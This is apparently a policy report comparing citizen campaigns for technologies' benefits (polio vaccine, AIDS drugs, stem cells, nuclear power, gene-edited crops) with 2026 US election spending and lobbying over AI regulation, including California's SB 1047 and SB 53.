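In the 1940s and 1950s, millions of ordinary Americans gave money towards a polio vaccine before any company had one to sell. Successful campaigns like this one for a technology's benefits are rare, but they help test the explanations for why people more often organize against risks.

### Dimes for a polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt, whose illness had left him unable to walk unaided, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It later took the name of its fundraising drive, the March of Dimes. Donations reached $66.9 million in 1954 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), or about 41 cents for every person in the country. The money supported Jonas Salk's research and paid for most of the trial of his polio vaccine that year.

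Volunteers helped run the trial by organizing clinics, record keeping, parents' meetings and transport, according to Infection Control Today's *Polio Victory Remembered on 50th Anniversary of Salk Vaccine Field Trials*. The March of Dimes says that 1.8 million children took part, but more than a million of them had no injections and served only for comparison. About 420,000 received the full course of vaccine and 200,000 a placebo. Their parents had agreed without a guarantee that the vaccine was safe.

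Polio killed about 3,000 Americans in the 1952 epidemic, by Philanthropy Roundtable's figures, while heart disease killed more than half a million. Yet by 1954 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis was collecting nearly half of all donations to health charities, according to PBS. Dread helps explain this, because polio struck children suddenly and parents had no reliable way to protect them. That dread helped a new technology, since people feared the disease more than the vaccine.

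Olson's theory explains the March of Dimes less easily. A parent could have given nothing and still had a child vaccinated, and no single dime made any difference. The foundation got people to give anyway, partly by asking for so little and by sending neighbours to ask for it. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* discusses a 1957 study by the sociologist David Sills, which found that most volunteers had joined because someone asked them. The foundation also helped to pay polio patients' medical bills, which gave families the kind of private benefit Olson thought large groups needed.

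No manufacturer was paying for the work, so donors had reason to think their money mattered. The foundation committed $9 million to buy vaccine before it knew the trial's results, so that companies would start production.

Public support for the polio vaccine survived a serious accident. In April 1955, soon after the government licensed the vaccine, batches from Cutter Laboratories containing live virus caused an outbreak that paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials suspended vaccination and then resumed it, and most parents still wanted their children to have it. The programme would probably have collapsed if people always judged harm from a vaccine more severely than harm from a disease. These parents had seen polio return every summer, so the harm from the disease was as vivid to them as the harm from the vaccine.

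### AIDS patients and the FDA

In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to AIDS drugs, and police arrested more than 170 of them. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which had formed in New York in March 1987, organized the protest. Many members had HIV and stood to gain years of life, or had friends who were dying of AIDS. The group paid for its campaigns with donations, art auctions and T-shirt sales.

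ACT UP taught people to blame the regulator when a patient died waiting for a drug. Its members also learned enough about trial design to debate it with researchers. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how this won them a say in AIDS research.

AIDS activists' clearest victory was the "parallel track", which let patients who could not join a trial take an experimental drug while the trial went on. About 20,000 people got ddI this way before the FDA approved it in October 1991. The next year the agency created "accelerated approval", which let a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a rise in immune-cell counts, provided it later confirmed that patients did better.

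Activists deserve only part of the credit. The FDA had approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, in the month ACT UP formed, after a trial in which 19 patients died on a placebo and only one died on the drug. Drug companies and officials in the Reagan administration also wanted quicker approvals. The FDA announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases eight days after the October protest, so it must have been working on them beforehand. The parallel track is better evidence of the activists' influence, because they had campaigned for that specific change.

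ACT UP was also clearly independent of the companies that gained from its success. In September 1989 its members chained themselves to a balcony inside the New York Stock Exchange to protest the price of AZT, and the manufacturer cut the price by 20 percent a few days later.

Some activists came to doubt that faster drug approval was always better. In 1993 a large European trial found that taking AZT before symptoms appeared did not prolong life. The following year the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a bigger trial before approving another drug, saquinavir. Other activists were furious. Patients with months to live could not wait for better evidence, while patients who had longer needed to know which drugs worked.

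This campaign fits Olson's argument about stakes better than the polio campaign does. Each patient had a great deal to gain, and many lived in the same neighbourhoods, where gay-rights groups already existed. They also had a single agency to pressure.

### California buys stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists hoped such cells could eventually replace damaged tissue in people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease and other illnesses. California's legislature blocked a billion-dollar plan to fund the research. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes and whose mother had Alzheimer's disease, then took a larger plan to the voters.

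California's stem cell measure, Proposition 71, proposed in November 2004 that the state borrow $3 billion and spend about $300 million a year for ten years. Beliefnet (2004) reported that supporters raised more than $25 million from Silicon Valley investors, executives such as Bill Gates, and wealthy parents of sick children. Klein alone gave about $3 million. Opponents raised about $400,000, nearly half of it from one evangelical Christian millionaire. The measure won 59 percent of the vote, Oransky reported the next day in *California OKs stem cell measure*.

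Supporters had outspent opponents by more than 60 to one. If the average relationship that Thomas found in earlier California votes held here, equal spending would have reduced the measure's support by about 11 points to 48 percent, just short of victory. That estimate extrapolates far from an average, and spending may have been so one-sided because few people cared enough to pay for the opposition.

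The polls suggest that the campaign persuaded people. Supporters led by 45 percent to 42 in August and by 46 to 39 in a later poll, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell bond issue has narrow lead in poll*. The opposition ended with 41 percent of the vote, so unless many people changed sides, nearly all of the 15 percent undecided in that later poll must have voted yes. Undecided voters more often reject an initiative.

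Not all opponents of Proposition 71 objected to embryo research, and some who campaigned against it supported abortion rights. The Center for Genetics and Society complained on its campaign website that the new institute would set its own rules, and that promises of cures were hard to evaluate because the research was so early. That was a reasonable objection, since the campaign for the measure relied so heavily on sick people's hopes.

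Proposition 71 is a counterexample to the idea that donors prefer to fund warnings. It is also an example of Olson's small group, in which a few members have enough at stake to pay for everyone. Klein was still paying in 2020, when he gave $8.08 million of the $19.73 million raised for a second bond measure, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. That measure passed with 51 percent of the vote.

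The ballot initiative mattered as much as the money. Supporters had lost in Washington and in the state legislature, and the initiative let them avoid both with a single vote.

### Reactors that were about to close

The citizens' groups that campaign for nuclear power have much less money. Mothers for Nuclear, the Californian group Environmental Progress, and Generation Atomic all formed in 2016. Generation Atomic recruits volunteers to lobby for reactors. European supporters started Nuklearia in Germany and Voices of Nuclear in France, and several groups held a joint rally in Munich in 2018. Their members mostly argue that closing reactors increases carbon emissions. Some work in the industry and would lose their jobs if reactors closed, but most supporters stand to gain little personally.

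The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is the best-known success of pro-nuclear advocates. In 2016 its owner agreed to close it by 2025, and California's regulators later approved the plan. But in September 2022 the legislature voted overwhelmingly to keep it open until 2030 and offered the owner a loan of up to $1.4 billion.

It is hard to give the groups most of the credit. They had been making the same argument for six years when the legislature changed its mind, and by then several other things had happened. A heat wave had caused rolling blackouts in 2020, and the plant supplied almost a tenth of the state's electricity. Natural gas prices roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022. Congress had also set aside $6 billion to rescue struggling reactors, and Governor Newsom cited that money when he first suggested an extension. The state's climate targets made it awkward to replace the plant with gas.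 Data centres can't explain the decision, because it came three months before ChatGPT's release set off the AI boom.

The groups did make it easier for politicians to change course. A governor who extends a reactor's life at the owner's request looks as if he is helping a utility, and having environmentalists and mothers beside him gives him a better answer to his critics. The groups also kept the case for the plant in public view during the years when its owner wanted to close it.

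National polls show a similar pattern. Gallup found that 44 percent of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2016, the year many of the groups formed. Support was 51 percent in early 2022 and 61 percent in 2025, so more than half of the rise came after the energy crisis of 2022 began. Gallup had suggested that cheap fuel explained the low figure in 2016. Pew Research Center, which asks about building more plants, found that support rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025, though most of the people who changed their minds had probably never heard of Generation Atomic.

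Germany had similar groups and the same energy crisis, but it kept its last three reactors open for only a few extra months. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, 59 percent of Germans said closing them was wrong. The Greens, who had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, were in the governing coalition and had already accepted one delay. Public support and an imminent closure were not enough to overcome their opposition.

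Where a company needs a reactor's electricity, citizens' groups matter even less. In 2024 the owner of the closed reactor at Three Mile Island decided to restart it because Microsoft had agreed to buy the power for 20 years to match what its data centres use. Nuclear power may lose some of its new supporters, though, if people who don't want a data centre nearby come to see a reactor as part of the same project.

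The revival is still good evidence for loss aversion, because these groups appeared when people were about to lose working reactors. In September 2021 Illinois legislators saved the Byron plant with a subsidy on the day its owner had planned to shut it down. Trade unions had campaigned hard for the subsidy because their members could name the jobs they would lose. New reactors have rarely inspired such effort from anyone except the companies and governments proposing them.

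### Europe's law on gene-edited crops

Supporters of gene-edited crops in the European Union won without an imminent closure or dying patients to help their case. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that these crops fell under the same strict law as older GM crops, in a case that a French small farmers' union had helped to bring. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a new law that exempts many gene-edited crops from those rules. It came into force in July, though most of its provisions apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the patent lawyers J A Kemp (2026).

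The law covers plants in which developers have changed DNA at chosen points or inserted DNA from other plants that breeders could have crossed with them. Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as Bt maize, stay under the old rules. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides the plants it covers into two categories.

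**Category 1** is for plants that could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. The test is mostly a matter of counting:

- A developer may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, at each point, or delete any number.
- Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such changes.
- The plant may have up to 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so its limit is 120.

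Larger insertions are allowed if the DNA comes from the gene pool available to conventional breeders and meets further conditions. Once authorities verify that a plant meets the criteria, farmers can grow it like any other crop, without a GM risk assessment. Seed bags must carry a label, but food doesn't have to.

**Category 2** contains all other plants made with these techniques. They still need a risk assessment, an authorization and labels on food, and each country may ban their cultivation. Any plant designed to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide belongs here, however small the change. Those were the main traits of the early GM crops, so the easier route excludes the uses that had caused most of the trouble.

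The public campaign for the law came largely from business, so by this report's definitions most of it was commercial promotion. Euroseeds' *European agri-food coalition welcomes adoption of NGT Regulation* (2026) is a joint statement by 30 organizations. They include associations of seed companies, pesticide makers, sugar manufacturers, snack producers and tractor builders, but no consumer or environmental groups.

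Farmers were the closest to an independent group of users, and they were divided. Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, signed the statement and hoped for better crop varieties. The European Coordination Via Campesina called the law a betrayal of farmers, consumers and small seed companies in *European Parliament approves the deregulation of GMO-NGT plants* (2026). Small farmers worry that they will depend on a few companies' patented seeds, or face infringement claims if patented traits turn up in their fields.

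Environmental groups objected most strongly to the loss of safety checks and food labels. In a press release, EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), Friends of the Earth Europe said the new crops would escape all traceability and monitoring. This overstates the case, because Category 1 plants will appear in a public database, officials must monitor the effects of gene-edited plants on sustainability, and governments can take emergency measures against a dangerous plant. But the group is right that shoppers will not be able to tell from an ordinary food label whether they are eating one of these plants.

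Some opponents had business interests of their own. VLOG, a German association that licenses a "non-GMO" seal, will have more reason to sell the seal once compulsory labels disappear. According to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*, organic producers won two concessions: a ban on gene-edited plants in organic farming, and the labels on seed.

The voting rules, which had long helped opponents of GM crops, now worked against them. In 2024 Parliament had asked for food labels and a ban on patents, but governments would not accept either. By June 2026 the governments had approved a compromise, and any amendment needed votes from a majority of Parliament's 720 members, including those absent. With about 660 present, that meant roughly 55 percent of those in the chamber. Meunier (2026) reports in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* that some amendments failed very narrowly.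 Others failed by wide margins, including one for which HowTheyVote's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* records 269 votes in favour and 357 against.

Consumer demand for these crops does not explain why the law passed, either. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an article by two legal scholars, argues that few Europeans still fear GM food, partly because they almost never see any in the shops. Meanwhile, politicians had begun to talk about drought, pesticides and competition with other countries. If the article is right, the coalition only needed the public to lose interest, which is much easier than persuading people to join a campaign.

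The victory may not be complete, because opponents could still challenge the law in court. England passed similar rules in 2025, and a judge has allowed a case against them to proceed because the minister had received wrong advice about his power to require labels (Bosse, 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*).

### What the winners had in common

The table shows how far each case had four conditions that seem to help.

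| Case | People who knew they would benefit | A loss already happening or close | Organized users | A clear decision to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | Patients, and parents of young children | Yearly epidemics | Yes, through the foundation | Less so: the goal was years of research |
| AIDS drugs | People with HIV | Illness and death | Yes | FDA approval and access to trials |
| Stem-cell research | Patients and their families | Illness | Some patient groups, but mainly rich donors | One state vote |
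| Diablo Canyon | Plant workers | Closure by 2025 | A few small groups | One law |
| Gene-edited crops | Seed companies and some farmers | Only the fear of falling behind | Trade and farm associations | One EU law |

Looking only at successful campaigns makes these conditions seem more powerful than they are. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, met all four when they campaigned for a cell therapy called NurOwn. In September 2023, 17 of the FDA's 19 voting advisers concluded that the evidence did not show it worked, and the manufacturer withdrew its application. German supporters of nuclear power also lost, although they had a closure to fight and a clear decision to demand.

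The conditions are more useful for explaining who organizes. People with an illness, or a job at a threatened plant, know what they stand to lose and can often find each other. Most new technologies have no such group at first, because their future users are scattered and have not yet lost anything by going without them. This evidence suggests that benefits lack advocates more because few benefits have a group of people already waiting for them than because people generally prefer bad news.

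Successful advocates of benefits often sounded like risk advocates, because they presented delay as the threat. ACT UP accused the FDA of letting people die. Supporters of Diablo Canyon warned of blackouts and higher emissions. Euroseeds' *A coalition of 26 food and feed associations urge swift adoption* (2025) warned that Europe "risks falling behind", and by the following June the industry was arguing that further amendments would delay the law.

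Warning about the harm of delay does not work by itself, however. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter that urged Greenpeace to stop opposing Golden Rice and asked how many poor people had to die before the world called this a crime against humanity. But the parents of the malnourished children they were speaking for had no organization of their own, and eight years later a Philippine court revoked the permit to grow the rice.

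## AI groups and their money on both sides

Campaigners against nuclear reactors and GM food had much less money than the companies they opposed. In the 2026 US elections, however, committees that wanted stricter AI rules spent more on candidates than committees that wanted lighter ones. Much of the money for stricter rules came through a nonprofit whose largest known donor is the AI company Anthropic, so the totals are poor evidence of how many citizens have organized.

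### Who warns about AI

The groups most worried about catastrophe generally have staff and donors but no dues-paying members. One example is the Center for AI Safety, which collected signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, is closer to the older protest movements because volunteers run local chapters and hold street demonstrations.

A few very rich patrons have paid for much of this work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gives away the fortune of Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. Walker's argument that patrons start and sustain groups fits these organizations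 better than Olson's theory does, because the organizations never had to persuade thousands of people to pay dues.

Several of the groups concerned with present harms are watchdogs that already campaigned against large companies. One of them, Demand Progress, launched a website during the campaign to show which candidates AI money had supported. Its adviser Colin McGlynn mentioned chatbots accused of flirting with children and discouraging people in distress from seeking help, Common Dreams reported. The Tech Oversight Project collected the industry's election advertisements in *Elections 2026* (2026) and accuses technology executives of enriching themselves at the expense of jobs, children's safety and civil rights.

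In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better. The money also covers research, education and the arts, so counting all of it as risk advocacy would repeat the mistake in the $850.9 million estimate for campaigns against GM crops.

Trade unions have by far the most members of any organizations that warn about AI. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which went on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers, has about 160,000. Almost all of these people joined for better pay or because their workplace was unionized, rather than because of AI. Their unions can now also use staff and dues to campaign about AI, a kind of political power that Olson called a by-product.

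Some parents have started campaigning after the death of a child. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI the next year. These parents can point to a specific death and a company they blame for it. A parent whose child learned algebra from a chatbot may be grateful but has no similar reason to go to a legislature.

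### Who argues for the benefits

Companies and investors pay most of the people who advocate for AI's benefits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia lobby in Washington, both directly and through trade associations. A few think tanks also advocate for AI, such as the Abundance Institute in Utah, which promotes other new technologies as well, but no large group of patients or ordinary users campaigns for it. Users already have the product, so they have even less reason to organize than the Americans who bought GM food without campaigning for it.

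Build American AI says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, the group found most of them through online advertisements that cost $500,000 to $600,000. That is about $1.00 to $1.20 per supporter. By the end of 2025, the group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives.

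The campaign's advertisements used appeals to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home, so even this campaign for benefits relied partly on fear of a loss. One included the line "Congress must act now", which might also have attracted people who wanted more regulation. Leaders of Leading the Future have since said the list has close to a million names. The people on it are probably real, but giving an email address to a website is much weaker evidence of support than paying yearly dues, as members of the environmental groups did.

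### Two election networks

American companies and rich donors can influence elections through *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on their own advertisements but may not give money to candidates. Transformer uses flattering labels for AI super PACs on both sides, calling those that want lighter regulation "pro-innovation" and those that want more regulation "pro-safety".

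Leading the Future, the main pro-innovation committee, launched in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the network's total from these four people and the Andreessen Horowitz firm at $125 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its main policy goal is a single national AI law that would override state laws, an approach called *preemption*.

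Public First, its main rival, started a few months later and also has a committee for each party. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. Most of their money comes from an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed giving it $40 million. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million himself, and Anthropic researchers also gave to its super PACs.

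The source of the money for Public First's election advertisements is less clear. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections. But Koltai found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $30 million from undisclosed sources. Anthropic's gifts may still have helped indirectly, because a group with $40 million for its other work can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

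Several smaller committees also count as pro-safety. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups involved, Gage (2026) divides the pro-safety side into two factions. The first fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic. It includes Public First; You Can Push Back, a committee financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen; and Dream NYC, whose donors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

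Gage calls the second faction AI populists, who object more to the people controlling AI than to the technology. Their committees are Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, and Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from technology workers and two unions of teachers and professors. One of those unions, the American Federation of Teachers, agreed in 2025 to run a $23 million AI training centre for teachers with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union can want both good training and strict rules, but its position shows how hard it is to find a large organization with no connection to AI companies.

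Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to groups on both sides, and treats the whole contest as one industry buying influence. That hides a disagreement, because the two networks asked for opposite laws. Public First's advertising is still risk advocacy, but a committee on either side that depends on a few large donors is very different from a citizens' group.

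### Three counts of the spending

Journalists and campaign-finance groups add up super PAC spending from the same federal filings, but their totals differ by millions of dollars, and they disagree about which side spent more.

| Count | Date | Lighter regulation | Stronger regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | $72.3 million |
| White | 3 November | Not separated | Not separated | $79 million |
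| PaidForPolitics | 11 November | $36.0 million | $26.8 million | $62.8 million |

The $79 million figure comes from the writer Molly White's tracker and covers spending on 68 House and Senate seats. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counts $50.2 million as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. These totals don't show which side of the AI dispute was ahead, because both sides supported candidates in both parties. Money spent against a Democrat in a primary apparently counts as help for Democrats, since it helps the candidate's Democratic rivals.

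PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* puts the pro-innovation side ahead because it includes only the two main networks. Transformer's pro-safety total is $17.6 million higher, mainly because it also includes committees such as You Can Push Back and Guardrails Alliance. A total of spending in favour of stricter rules should include them.

The difference between $72.3 million and $79 million is harder to explain. Timing can't explain it, because White's count is both earlier and higher. Transformer's pro-innovation total may leave out advertisements attacking candidates. PaidForPolitics found that Leading the Future's network spent $27.9 million supporting candidates, the same figure Transformer gives for the entire pro-innovation side, and another $8.2 million opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Adding that $8.2 million to Transformer's $72.3 million would give $80.5 million, close to White's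 figure. But the match may be a coincidence, because Transformer's tracker did list attacks on Bores in April, when it had the pro-innovation side ahead by $8.15 million to $3.56 million.

Pro-safety committees were ahead with either pro-innovation figure. The higher figure, $36.0 million, reduces their lead from $16.5 million to $8.4 million, and a single primary accounts for all of that remaining lead.

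### The primary in New York's 12th District

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is so Democratic that the winner of the party's June 2026 primary was almost certain to win the seat. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models.

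Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.2 million against Bores. It said in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Pro-safety committees spent $19.2 million supporting him, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. About $15 million of that came from Public First's network.

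Bores lost, although the super PACs supporting him had outspent those opposing him by more than two to one. Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, won with 39 percent of the vote. No AI company had spent much to elect Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, according to Fortune (2026).

Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores, but not his policy. The group may still have frightened other politicians, who now know that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Bores, however, said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

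The result is also only weak evidence that the pro-safety money was wasted. Bores might have done worse without it, and voters had several reasons for their choices. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who cared only about that issue could have chosen either man.

This one race, in a Manhattan district, received about a third of all the AI money in White's count. Without it, the pro-safety side's total falls to about $25 million and the pro-innovation side's, using the PaidForPolitics figure, to about $28 million. So the two sides spent similar amounts elsewhere.

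### What happened in November

By Gage's count, Leading the Future's network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three. The most expensive was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. Estimates of its spending there range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The winner, the Democrat Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The network also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina.

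On the pro-safety side, the AI populists appeared to do best. Gage reports that all 11 candidates they opposed lost, but Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, is on the lists of both Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, so there were only ten. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

Public First provides a better test because it made the same case for AI safety while supporting candidates from both parties. Among the Public First candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their views on AI, the Republicans should have done better.

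The race in Florida's 25th District also suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so here the Democratic wave helped the pro-innovation side.

Groups with no special interest in AI had similar results. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* calculates how much of each group's general-election spending went to the winning side. The share was 3 percent of $345.1 million for the largest super PAC supporting Republicans in Senate races, and all of $281.5 million for WinSenate, which supports Democrats. A pro-safety committee that supported Democrats would probably have done well even if its advertisements had no effect.

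A committee can also get a good record by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Before November, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, 25 of whom had won their primaries, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future used as a model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

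In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by then and still had $34 million. Campaign experts told Sledge that the committees were avoiding close races because AI had become so unpopular. The committees may also have wanted good relations with the likely winners. Spending on safe races for that reason is sensible for a lobby, but it doesn't help measure the lobby's power over voters.

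Most of the advertisements didn't mention AI. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, while in Texas it praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements paid for by AI and cryptocurrency committees in the Illinois primaries only occasionally referred to those industries.

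One exception, besides the attacks on Bores, was in Kansas, where a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the senator the group supported, Roger Marshall, lost. But the group spent only $81,000 on the race, and it was a bad year for Republicans like Marshall.

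Voters may have been thinking about AI even if the advertisements weren't about it. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. People often tell pollsters that an issue mattered when they would have voted for the same party anyway, so this is weak evidence that AI changed many results. The local votes on data centers are much better evidence of what people wanted, because those ballot questions covered nothing else.

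### Adding lobbying and advertising

Companies also spend money on lobbying, with which they have more experience than with super PACs. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, which draws on data from the research group OpenSecrets, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million, apparently on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta disclosed about $26 million for that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each. A full total for 2026 isn't available yet because companies don't have to report on the last quarter until January.

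If the four companies lobbied at the same rate in 2026, their two-year total would be about $102 million, more than twice what pro-safety super PACs spent on candidates. But companies also lobby on taxes, privacy, competition and trade, and federal reports don't divide the money by subject. The pro-innovation side was $8.4 million behind in super PAC spending, using its higher total. Lobbying would close that gap if at least a twelfth of the four companies' spending was for lighter AI rules, which seems likely.

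That comparison leaves out the $40 million Anthropic gave for work other than elections. If Public First Action spent it all in the same two years, the pro-innovation side would have spent as much only if nearly half of the four companies' lobbying money went toward seeking lighter AI rules. But the comparison also leaves out lobbying by Amazon, Microsoft and the trade associations, and Build American AI's advertisements. It is therefore unclear which side spent more on AI policy overall.

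The pro-innovation side has more money in reserve. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, according to Stan, and says it is preparing for 2028. Meta put another $65 million into two committees of its own, which had spent nothing by June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but the donors can afford to try again.

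Companies far outspend groups that warn about AI's risks once product advertising is included. The advertisements rarely promote legislation, but they show the public what AI is good for more often than any campaign group could. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advertised AI products during the Super Bowl, American football's championship game. Thirty seconds of airtime cost about $8 million, roughly what Leading the Future's network spent on its entire campaign against Alex Bores.

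## What the advocacy has done to AI regulation

Campaigners and companies spend this money to change the law, so one way to measure their influence is to compare what each side asked for with what lawmakers enacted. In the United States and Europe, risk advocates have done much to bring AI hazards to legislators' attention, but companies have had more influence over how much the resulting laws require. Companies have had less success getting new laws they wanted passed.

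### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about AI models powerful enough to help cause a catastrophe. Its backers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a disaster, and be able to shut it down. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed their yearly certifications, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The state could have sued a company whose plan fell short even if nobody had been harmed.

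OpenAI and many Silicon Valley investors opposed the bill, but Anthropic bargained over it. In a July letter to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made the changes it listed. Wiener amended the bill about three weeks later. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups behind the bill, describes the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

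| What Anthropic asked for | Did it get it? |
|---|---|
| Penalties mainly after a catastrophe, not before | Largely: fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat |
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another state agency took over its main duties |
| Courts to consider the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a company took reasonable care | Yes |
| No rule on uniform pricing | Yes |
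| No mention of perjury | Yes |
| An exemption for smaller modifications of existing models | Yes, below $10 million |
| No identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | No |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | No |

Anthropic clearly had some influence on the changes, since Wiener said at the time that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. But these matches don't prove that Anthropic obtained the changes alone. Calvin credits discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers, and says startups had also complained about the pricing rule. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could help prevent serious risks, though it still disliked parts of the auditing rules.

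Companies had also shaped the bill's main requirement, a safety plan, before Wiener introduced the bill. Anthropic pointed out in its July letter that the required plans resembled policies that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntarily. Risk advocates wanted to make such plans compulsory and punish companies whose plans were poor.

The Assembly passed the bill, which Elon Musk supported and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticized, by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings (Los Angeles Times,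 *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also warned that it might curtail innovation (quoted in GZERO Media).

Newsom's objection to the bill's narrow focus on large models probably wasn't decisive, because exactly a year later he signed a law that also concentrates on them. The new law required much less of the companies, which suggests the burden on industry mattered more to him than the bill's focus.

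### What California enacted instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on AI policy, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener had introduced his next bill, SB 53, that January with protection for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing power. In July he added safety duties, including independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the audits before the final vote.

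California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the developers it covers to report serious incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Fines can reach $1 million. The law has no shutdown requirement and leaves out the liability rules in the earlier bill, SB 1047.

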